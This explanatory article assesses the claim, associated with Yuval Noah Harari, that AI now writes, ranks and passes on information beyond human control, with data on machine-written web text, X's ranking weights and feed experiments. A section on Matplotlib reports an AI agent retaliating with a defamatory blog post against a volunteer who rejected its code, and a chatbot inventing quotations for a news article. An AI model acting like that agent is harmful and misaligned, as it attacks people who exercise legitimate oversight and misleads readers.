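# AI systems that generate and spread information beyond human understanding or control

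## What the claim is and how an information network works

According to a widely discussed view, artificial intelligence (AI) is the first information technology that can write new material, choose what people see and pass material to other machines with no person in between. As more information spreads this way, people lose the ability to understand and steer the flow of information around them. The best-known advocate of this view is the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari.

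Harari laid the groundwork for the claim in *Homo Deus* (2016), which treated information, rather than *Homo sapiens*, as the real hero of history. The claim about AI reached a general audience through his essay in *The Economist*, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. Harari argued that laws, religions and money all consist of stories, so a machine that masters language gains power over all of them. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, which dates the essay to 28 April 2023, rated its argument above "the usual Luddite scare". *Nexus* (2024) expanded the argument into a history of information from the Stone Age onwards. The 2025 paperback contains new and updated material, and Harari returned to the theme in a speech at Davos in 2026.

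The claim has four parts, and evidence may support one of them while it tells against another:

1. Machines originate content. They produce texts, images and sounds that no person composed.
2. Machines select content. Software settles which items reach which people.
3. Machines pass content to one another, so that one system's output becomes another's input before anyone reads it.
4. People can no longer follow or steer the result.

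Researchers can test the first three by counting items and tracing their paths. The fourth is harder to test because it needs a standard for what counts as following and steering. The first three also don't imply the fourth. A publisher could print only machine-written novels and stay in full control if its editors read each one first. Conversely, a social network could carry only posts by people and still show them in an order that nobody can explain.

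In *Nexus*, Harari states as a present fact that AI "can make decisions and create new ideas by itself". He describes the loss of understanding and control as a future danger, in which a web of algorithms might come to manage people's lives until "we can no longer comprehend the forces that control us, let alone stop them".

### The four operations

An information network is a set of people, documents and machines linked by messages, which its members pass on, store and act on. Examples include a village, an army with carrier pigeons, the Catholic Church and the internet. To keep any such network running, someone or something must write messages, select among them, transmit them and store them. Writers then draw on the stored messages to produce new ones, as when a reporter reads old clippings before starting a story.

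The first three parts of the claim concern writing, selecting and transmitting information. Storage becomes relevant when developers train new machines on stored material. Three kinds of software now do much of this work.

A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a statistical model of text. Its developers feed it vast amounts of writing, cut into short pieces (words or parts of words), and have it predict each piece from those before it. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the correct pieces slightly more probable. The finished model writes by the same procedure. After the words "The fire broke out", it might, for example, give "at" a probability of 30 per cent, "in" 20 per cent and "shortly" 5 per cent. The program picks one, adds it to the text and has the model predict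 again, until the article is complete. The result can contain sentences that nobody has written before. This basic procedure does not check whether those sentences are true, although developers add further training and search tools to make the output more accurate.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal. A person or another program supplies the goal and a list of tools, such as a web search, a file store or an account on a social network. The model writes a request to use a tool, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text to continue from. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the program reaches a limit. An agent that keeps a local news page up to date, for example, could search, read, draft and post. The operator decides whether a person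 must approve each step. Harari uses the word "agent" more loosely, for anything that decides by itself and is therefore more than a tool.

A recommender system is software that ranks items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. It takes the available items, perhaps many thousands of posts or videos, and uses the user's past behaviour to estimate how likely he or she is to click on each one, watch it to the end or share it. It combines these estimates into a score for each item, shows the items with the highest scores, and records what the user does next to inform later predictions. Engineers choose which responses count and how heavily, but the software calculates the order in which each person sees the items, and no employee looks at it.

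### One news item in 1900, in 2015 and today

In this illustrative example, a fire destroys a grain warehouse in a port town, and a report of it passes through the four operations in three different years. The last column follows a route with as little human involvement as current software allows.

| Operation | 1900 | 2015 | Today, on an automatic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A reporter decides what to put in the report, and a subeditor decides what to cut. | A reporter decides what to write, and an editor approves the story for the newspaper's website. | An AI agent finds the fire in the emergency service's public log, drafts a story and posts it. No person decides. |
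| Selecting | An editor at a news agency decides whether to wire the report. An editor at each newspaper decides whether to print it, and on which page. | An editor decides on its place on the home page. On social networks, a recommender system ranks it for each user. | A recommender system ranks it for each user, and a chatbot picks it as material for an answer. A person decides only what to open or ask. |
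| Transmitting | Telegraph operators, printers and newsboys carry the words and decide nothing about them. | Readers decide whether to share it. Automated accounts repost it. | Other agents read the story, rewrite it and post their own versions. No person decides, unless a reader shares it too. |
| Storing | A librarian decides whether to clip and file it. | The newspaper's database keeps it, and search engines copy it. No person decides. | Automatic collectors copy it into archives from which developers later train new models. No person decides. |

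In 1900, information already passed through machines at several points, but the telegraph and the press only reproduced words that people had written and chosen. Harari makes the same distinction in his essay, where he says that the printing press and radio spread human cultural ideas but never produced any of their own.

By 2015 people still did the writing, but software did much of the selecting. Harari's example is QAnon, an American conspiracy movement that formed around anonymous online messages. To the best of his knowledge, people wrote all of the messages and bots only helped spread them. He expected the next step to be a cult whose sacred texts were written by a machine. He also expected readers to give up newspapers and put their questions to a single AI "oracle", which is roughly the role of the chatbot in the last column. *Nexus* takes its recent cases mostly from the 2010s, because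 Harari thinks we now have a little historical perspective on that decade, so its detailed evidence comes largely from the period of the middle column.

People still have a role in the last column: they set up the news page, wrote the agent's instructions, and chose what the recommender system should reward and which pages the collectors may copy. They made these decisions before the fire, about whole classes of items rather than this report. Reporters and editors also still work on routes much like the older ones, and only measurement can show how much of the traffic each route carries.

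### Harari's theory of information

Before discussing computers, Harari gives a general account of what information does in human societies. He argues against what he calls the "naive view", which holds that information is an attempt to represent reality, that a successful attempt is truth, and that enough truth brings both power and wisdom. People who hold this view accept that errors happen but expect more information to correct them. A single doctor with a single patient may mistake the cause of an epidemic, but thousands of doctors with data on millions of patients are less likely to. If the doctors conspire to hide what they know, open records and investigative journalists will expose them. On this view, disagreements about values also come from a lack of information, so a racist, for example, is someone who has not yet learned enough biology and history.

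Harari finds this outlook in an 1858 editorial's claim that old hostilities between nations could not survive the telegraph, and in the American judge Louis Brandeis's 1927 opinion that the remedy for false speech is more speech. Ronald Reagan expressed it in 1989 when he predicted that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control. Harari considers Google's mission statement, about organising the world's information, the most succinct form of this outlook.

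He concedes that the naive view is sometimes right. Around 1797, only about half of German children lived to fifteen. By 2020, 99.5 per cent did, and he argues that medicine could not have achieved this without collecting and sharing enormous amounts of data.

Harari's disagreement is about what information is. He argues that most information is not an attempt to represent anything, but that it always connects things. Music sets soldiers marching in step, though it makes no sense to ask whether a march is true. DNA contains no picture of a lion, yet it joins trillions of cells into a zebra that can run away from lions. Information that does represent something can connect people whether or not it is accurate. About 600 million people watched the moon landing in July 1969, and the genuine pictures gave them a shared sense of awe. A video that denies the landing can also bind its audience together,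 through anger at the establishment. Harari's largest example is the Bible, which has connected billions of people even though it misdescribes the origins of human populations and the causes of epidemics.

Harari gives a smaller example in *Nexus*. The first chapter opens with Cher Ami, the carrier pigeon that supposedly saved an encircled American battalion in October 1918 by carrying its position through German fire. The next chapter reports what the historian Frank Blazich found when he went back to the military records in 2021. Headquarters had learned the battalion's location about twenty minutes before the pigeon arrived, and there is no proof that the bird was Cher Ami. The legend was good publicity for the army, and in time even survivors of the battalion came to accept it.

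Such stories matter so much to him because they let networks grow large. A person can know only a few hundred others closely, so a network based only on acquaintance would stay small. A shared story lets any number of people cooperate, even if they have never met, as the 1.4 billion members of the Catholic Church do. Large networks therefore rely on fictions to keep order. In published notes on the book, Wink (2025) summarises the outcome as a balance between truth and order.

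Harari still believes in truth, which he defines as an accurate representation of certain aspects of a reality that everyone shares. He rejects what he calls the populist view, in which information is only a weapon and every claim to truth is a bid for power. He argues that accurate accounts are rare and take effort to produce, so as the volume of information grows, common kinds that take little effort will tend to swamp them unless people take extra steps to favour the truth.

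The most important of those extra steps is the self-correcting mechanism, an institution's standing practice of finding and repairing its own errors. Harari names independent courts and peer-reviewed journals as examples. The Kirkus review of *Nexus* highlights the book's contrast between the United States constitution, which provides for its own amendment, and holy books that believers regard as infallible. Such a mechanism needs someone who can notice a mistake and has the power to act on it. On the route of 1900, the subeditor and the editors could each have held back a false report of the fire, and the newspaper could have printed a correction the next day. On the automatic route, a check before publication exists only if someone has built it into the software.

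Strong self-correction can destabilise an information network from within. Harari contrasts the scientific disciplines, where self-correction is strong, with the Catholic Church, where it has been weak. Weak mechanisms helped make calamities such as the early modern witch hunts possible, yet the Church has been perhaps the most successful institution in history in longevity, spread and power. Harari allows that it may have lasted partly because it corrected itself so little. He still concludes that people should do the "hard and rather mundane work" of building institutions that correct themselves well. A review of *Nexus* in California Review of Books quotes this passage and calls the hope a long shot, given the many failures the book recounts.

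## How machines write and publish, and how much of the web they have written

Text from a language model joins an information network only when a person or a program publishes it. People automate publishing to different degrees. Three arrangements are common, and each leaves a person with fewer decisions than the one before.

In assisted writing, a person asks a chatbot for a draft, edits it and posts it. The model may supply nearly every sentence, but the person still chooses the subject, approves the wording and decides when to post it. People vary widely in how much care they take. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine-written text, cites several website builders, including Wix and Durable, that advertise a finished site within minutes. A shop owner who uses one may check all of the text before publishing it or publish it without reading any.

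In a scheduled pipeline, a person writes a program that produces and posts items by a fixed rule. It might collect the evening's football results, send each one to a language model with the same instruction, and publish the match reports at eleven o'clock. The owner chooses the kind of subject, the instruction and the timetable, and can predict fairly well what will appear, but nobody decides on any particular report.

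A free-running agent is an AI agent that has its own accounts and chooses the subject, wording and timing of its posts as it goes along. Its operator decides whether to start it, what general instructions to give it and when to switch it off.

Publication is autonomous when no person chose or approved the particular item before it appeared. Scheduled pipelines and free-running agents both publish this way, but only a free-running agent is likely to publish something its operator did not foresee at all.

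### The agent that attacked a volunteer programmer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a flood of machine-written contributions to the project. People had copied some from a chatbot, and agents had submitted others on their own.

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, submitted a change to Matplotlib that promised a small gain in speed (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the project, closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and it had reserved this task for beginners to learn from. The agent replied with a link to a blog article of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

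The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents that had come out weeks earlier. At first nobody knew who operated the agent. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh thought it self-evident that a machine had written and uploaded the article, and he considered two explanations for the attack. The operator might have ordered it or given the agent a standing instruction to retaliate, or it might have come from the general personality description that OpenClaw agents keep in a file called SOUL.md.

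The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* gives his version. He wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He ran it on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. He had the agent set up scheduled jobs to look for mentions of itself on GitHub (the site where programmers share code), find new projects and submit changes. His messages were short, such as "Any blog updates?" and "Respond how you want." He claims he neither started the article nor read it before it appeared.

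He also published the personality file. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contains instructions to hold strong opinions, champion free speech and push back against anyone who tries to bully it. It does not mention Shambaugh or include instructions to write articles about critics. The text differs from OpenClaw's standard version, but both the operator and the agent could edit the file, so it isn't possible to tell from the file alone who made the changes.

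The case for full autonomy therefore depends largely on the word of the agent's anonymous operator, who has reason to play down his part. Shambaugh believes him, but thinks the question makes little practical difference, since either way one person can now harass many others with little effort and without being traced. The answer does affect where the case belongs on the ladder. If the operator ordered the article, this was assisted writing with hardly any editing. If he told the truth, a free-running agent chose the target, wording and timing, though he had given it a blog and a combative personality. In a later post reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh points out that the operator never explained why he kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

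Press coverage added more errors. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never written or said. His blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that the journalists had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made up plausible ones when it could not open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The article had named human authors, any of whom could have checked the quotations against the blog. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, which mentions the false quotations, later made a smaller error by attributing the rule on human contributions to "GitHub policy", whereas Shambaugh describes it as matplotlib's own.

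The agent's article also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the article.

### How much of the web models have written

To measure how common machine writing is, researchers sample web pages and run an AI-text detector on them. A detector is a classifier that estimates from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. Developers train it on texts known to be written by people or by models until it can tell the two apart by word choice and sentence structure.

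Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled web pages saved by the Internet Archive, covering 33 monthly intervals from August 2022 to May 2025. They used the oldest saved copy of each page, kept only English text, and judged each page by its longest paragraph, leaving out pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. They compared four AI-text detectors and chose Pangram v3, a commercial product that made no mistakes in their tests on texts of more than 50 words.

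By mid-2025 the detector classified roughly 35 per cent of newly published websites as written either entirely by AI or by a person with AI's help, up from zero before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, reports a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots, dated between January 2021 and July 2026, in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that also supplies training text for new models. Pangram's free, open detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of the pages in the last snapshot.

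The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of pages. Dolezal and colleagues counted new pages, while a Common Crawl snapshot mixes new pages with old ones that no chatbot could have written. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the flagged share rose to 35 per cent. If all the flagged pages are recent, recent pages make up 10/35, or about 29 per cent, of the snapshot. Allowing for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on older pages lowers this to about 26 per cent. Either proportion is plausible for an archive that keeps collecting old pages.

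However, the match is looser than it appears. According to the methodology the Pew Research Center published with the essay, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset. For example, news sites and blogs may well date their pages more often than shops do, and they may use AI at a different rate.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Detectors make two kinds of mistake: they miss some machine-written pages and they flag some human-written ones. Let p be the true share of machine-written pages. Sensitivity, s, is the share of those pages that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags. The observed share of flagged pages, o, is then

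o = s × p + f × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (o − f) / (s − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. In an invented example, a detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent flags 9 per cent of a sample of pages. If its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, the true share is 0.08/0.89, or 9.0 per cent. If the false-positive rate is 5 per cent, the true share is 0.04/0.85, or 4.7 per cent. The estimate falls by almost half because most pages are human-written, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. In the second case, people would have written more than half of the flagged pages.

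AI-text detectors can wrongly flag human writing far more often on real web pages than in laboratory tests. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set the open Pangram detector so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human texts in a standard test set. They ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost no machine-written text was online. It flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages.

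Visokay and colleagues built these error rates into a statistical model and applied it to 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8 per cent for English-only pages and 17.0 per cent for pages with no English. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

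Their figure for English is about three times Pew's, though both teams used the same archive, the same open detector and snapshots one month apart. Machine-written pages that the detector missed explain only a little of the gap. Visokay and colleagues found that this detector caught about 72.5 per cent of English texts written entirely by a model. With that sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the formula raises Pew's 10 per cent to only about 12.6 per cent. It would give 32.8 per cent only if the detector caught fewer than three in ten machine-written pages.

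The two teams also used different cut-offs. Pew's wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, so it was probably the stricter of the two and let more of the lightly edited text pass. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. These differences may not account for the whole gap.

The model used by Visokay and colleagues combines two detectors for English, but one of them, Binoculars, was hardly better than chance at separating machine text from human text on actual web pages. The results therefore depend mostly on the other, the open Pangram detector. The narrow range they give for the overall share, 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, holds only if their assumptions about that detector are right. For English-language pages, the two studies together support a range from about a tenth to a third.

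All three studies also rely on detectors from the same company, so they are less independent than they look. Pew Research Center researchers checked the open detector against Pangram's commercial one and found that they agreed on 96 per cent of pages. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors can agree often by labelling nearly everything human. Visokay and colleagues found that the open detector and a later commercial version tend to miss the same texts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that both are right.

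Two studies agree on where machine writing is most common. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about one in ten .com pages in 2026, but on only about 1 per cent of pages at American universities (.edu) and government bodies (.gov). Visokay and colleagues found higher rates in the same order. They also grouped sites by the number and importance of the other sites linking to them, and found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group and 11.6 per cent in the most connected. The two least connected groups account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. They consist largely of personal sites, local organisations and small businesses such as roofing contractors and dog-walking services.

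None of these figures covers the big social networks. Common Crawl can't collect pages behind a login, and many platforms block it. Detectors are also unreliable on texts as short as a typical post.

### Machine wording and human decisions

Detectors look for machine wording, which doesn't show whether a person decided to publish the text. A flagged page could involve any degree of human control. Its author may have dictated the facts to a chatbot, rewritten the draft twice and signed the result, or a pipeline may have posted it automatically. Detectors would also miss an account that automatically reposts articles by human journalists, because its posts contain no machine wording.

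In one test, Visokay and colleagues ran the open Pangram detector on a collection of essays and scientific texts that included 258 pieces that recruited writers had produced with a language model. The model had typically supplied about three-quarters of the text. The detector flagged 94 per cent of these pieces, even though a person had helped write every one. The counts therefore don't measure autonomous publication, which might account for most of the flagged pages or very few of them.

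A detector score is even weaker evidence about a single author. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues use the case to warn against treating an uncertain measurement as a verdict.

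### What the new text is like

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about what AI text is doing to the web. They chose a measure for each fear, calculated it for every month, and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text. The table gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship. They counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

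| As AI text spreads... | Monthly measure | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the range of ideas shrinks | similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| false statements become more common | share of checked claims that evidence refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| writing becomes artificially cheerful | share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| pages link less to outside sources | links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
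| texts grow longer and say less | how much a computer can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| individual styles disappear | overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the claims about narrowing ideas and a cheerful tone passed the test. In a separate survey of American adults, with about 300 answers to each question, a majority leaned towards believing all six claims. The most widely held belief, at 83 per cent, was that individual styles are disappearing.

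A monthly correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with AI text. Comparing the pages directly is more informative. To measure similarity of meaning, Dolezal and colleagues used a program to convert each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with related content get similar lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. Pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of other pages averaged 0.053, so the AI pages were about a third more alike, though both groups remained very varied.

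The difference in tone was larger, with an average positive sentiment score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest. Part of both differences may come from the kinds of page that people use AI to write. Advertising copy for local businesses, for example, is cheerful and repetitive no matter who writes it.

The result on false statements is the most reassuring of the six, but it is based on the least data. A language model picked out up to five factual claims from each article, and 50 paid annotators looked for evidence for or against them. Each annotator handled five articles, so they checked at most 250 over the whole period, or about eight a month. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise in falsehoods.

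## How machines decide what people see

The effect of machine-written text depends on which items reach readers. On the large social networks, a recommender system chooses what to show each time someone opens the app. It gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user will respond to each one, and sorts them by a score that combines the predictions. Developers then train the model further on what the user does, which changes its later predictions.

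The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + ... + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is that response's weight. Responses that suggest annoyance have negative weights.

In this hypothetical example, either of two posts about the warehouse fire could appear at the top of one user's feed. Post A is a photograph with a message thanking the firefighters. Post B accuses the warehouse's owner of arson.

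| Response | Weight | Probability for post A | Probability for post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 8% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| "Not interested" | −40 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Post A, the photograph, scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.21. Post B, the accusation, scores 0.08 + 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.25, so it comes first. If an engineer lowers the weight of a reply from 5 to 3 and the user, posts and predictions stay the same, post A scores 0.19 and post B scores 0.15, so the photograph comes first. The order flips at a weight of 4.

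The model learns the probabilities from a very large number of users' past responses. People at the company choose the weights, often after testing several versions on groups of users. An engineer can therefore know exactly how much a reply counts without knowing why the model expects a particular user to reply to a particular post.

### The published code of X

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking system than its large competitors have. In August 2026 it released the code that ranks and filters its default "For You" feed, including the weights. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the release is 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one.

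JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog article whose author read the code with the help of an AI, follows a request through the system. The software collects a few thousand candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. A model called Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The software keeps the best 50 posts so that it can still show 35 after later checks remove some.

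These are some of the August weights, from JOPR and from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| "Not interested" | about −43 |
| Muting the author | about −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

JOPR explains that the weights multiply a prediction about one viewer, and that the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny. For example, a 20 per cent chance of a like adds 0.1 to the score, while a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report subtracts only about 0.02.

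The software then adjusts the sum. To keep one prolific account from filling the screen, it multiplies the score of an author's second post in the same feed by 0.625 and the score of the third by about 0.44. It also reduces the scores of posts by accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter. Separate rules can hide a post altogether, and they are stricter for posts by accounts the user doesn't follow.

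These numbers go out of date quickly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of successive releases, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. Two of these steps are exactly 10 per cent and the last is 5 per cent, which suggests that someone is adjusting the weight by hand or by a simple rule. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so "not interested" now outweighs a like by about 79 to 1, compared with about 86 to 1 in August.

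The published code also omits the systems that use X's Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X says spammers would exploit them. Publishing the code also doesn't prove that X's servers run it. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Elon Musk, the owner of X, promised in July to open the entire codebase after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that the running system matches the published code.

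### Who supervises the ranking

People supervise such systems, as a dispute over angry replies on X shows. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users who filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers compared each user's "For You" feed with the feed of accounts they followed. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

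The researchers trace this to replies, which people often write in anger and the ranking formula rewards. According to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?*, replies made up 6.8 per cent of interactions but had a disproportionate influence. The study was observational, and it describes an older version of the system because its data come from September and October 2024.

Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, answered that the finding was no longer true. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more provocative content. In July 2026 it therefore raised the weight of a predicted reply for posts by friends. Bier calls this a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making it four times as large.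 The change applies only when two users follow each other. Bier says provocative content fell sharply as a result, but his statement is the only evidence for this.

In this case managers noticed a harmful pattern, identified the prediction that caused it and decided to change its weight in the formula. They did this years after the formula began rewarding replies. No employee had approved showing the provocative posts to particular readers.

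Setting the weights gives only limited control over the order of posts, because the model's predictions also affect it. A researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argues in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of responses through insults and outrage. Musk would then not need to order a political slant, because the model could produce one once it has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it identifies something nobody could find by reading the source code, which does not contain what the model has learned from users.

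### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's main example of a ranking system that harmed a whole society is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Soldiers and allied civilians killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. For years before the campaign, false stories and calls for violence against the Rohingya had circulated on Facebook, which for most users in Myanmar was practically the whole internet.

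Harari accepts in *Nexus* that people wrote the hateful posts and carried out the killings, but he argues that Facebook's algorithms made their own decision to spread those posts rather than, for example, sermons on compassion. Executives had set the goal of increasing user engagement, and the algorithms discovered by trial and error that outrage increased engagement. He therefore compares the algorithms to newspaper editors rather than printing presses. He regards this as the first ethnic cleansing campaign that was partly the fault of a nonhuman intelligence, even if the algorithms deserve only a small part of the blame.

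In 2018, the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response slow and ineffective. It said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence needed a thorough and independent examination, and regretted that the company had not provided data on hate speech in the country.

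Facebook commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility, an American consultancy. When Facebook published the review in November 2018, it accepted the conclusion that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". One reason was a lack of staff. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people reviewing problematic posts for Facebook could speak Burmese.

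Amnesty International blamed the ranking more directly, concluding in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya. The report drew partly on leaked internal research, including a 2016 finding that most sign-ups to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendations. That finding concerned political groups in Germany, so it shows that the software could lead people to extremist groups but doesn't measure its effect in Myanmar.

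Much of the hatred might have spread even without ranking. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that the army had secretly run a large propaganda operation on Facebook through fake accounts and pages. In September 2017, chain messages warning of imminent attacks reached many people through Messenger, Facebook's private message service, where senders choose the recipients. The persecution is also older than Facebook. Army operations drove some 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992.

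A system that rewarded posts for getting responses probably widened the audience for hateful posts, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. To find out, researchers would need records of how many people saw each post because the software recommended it, and how many saw it because a friend or a page they followed had shared it. They would still have to estimate how the extra views affected people's behaviour.

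Similar arguments continue about more recent violence. Amnesty International (2025) examined X's published algorithm in connection with the 2024 racist riots in Britain. The riots followed false claims that a Muslim immigrant or asylum-seeker had carried out a deadly attack. Researchers can learn from published code what a system rewards, but not how many rioters saw a post because of that system.

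The Myanmar case supports part of Harari's claim about supervision. Nobody at Facebook approved the individual recommendations, and hardly anyone there could have read them. But people had set the system's goal and decided how many Burmese speakers to employ.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Experiments can measure an effect that case histories only suggest. Researchers assign users at random to different feeds and compare the groups afterwards.

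The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, their owner. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform for three months. Those with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

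In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 users. This also had no measurable effect on the users' attitudes.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did find an effect. They worked without X's help, using a browser extension that rearranged each participant's X feed before it appeared. A language model scored every political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed, and in the other it inserted more of them. After three days without changes, the new ranking ran for a week in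 the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder, compared with control groups whose feeds were unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to about three years of change in American public feeling. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025. Northeastern University put its effects at about 2 degrees in each direction.

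The uncertainty range for the warmer group is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The final survey took place one day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the change lasted. Participants' anger and sadness changed by 4 or 5 points out of 100 while they were reading, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

A longer experiment during the 2024 US presidential election supports the same conclusion. For six months, its ranking systems changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X to promote content that bridges political divides. The gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. A broader index of hostility between the parties improved by 0.03 standard deviations, which is very small.

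In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Neither switch changed how people felt about the other party.

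These results differ partly because the experiments changed different things. A newest-first feed removes some hostile posts but adds untrustworthy ones, so its effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of post they expected to cause hostility, and recruited only people whose feeds already contained politics.

The asymmetry on X offers another explanation. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after the ranking stopped. An experiment that turns ranking off, as the one on Facebook did, could therefore miss an effect that had built up over years.

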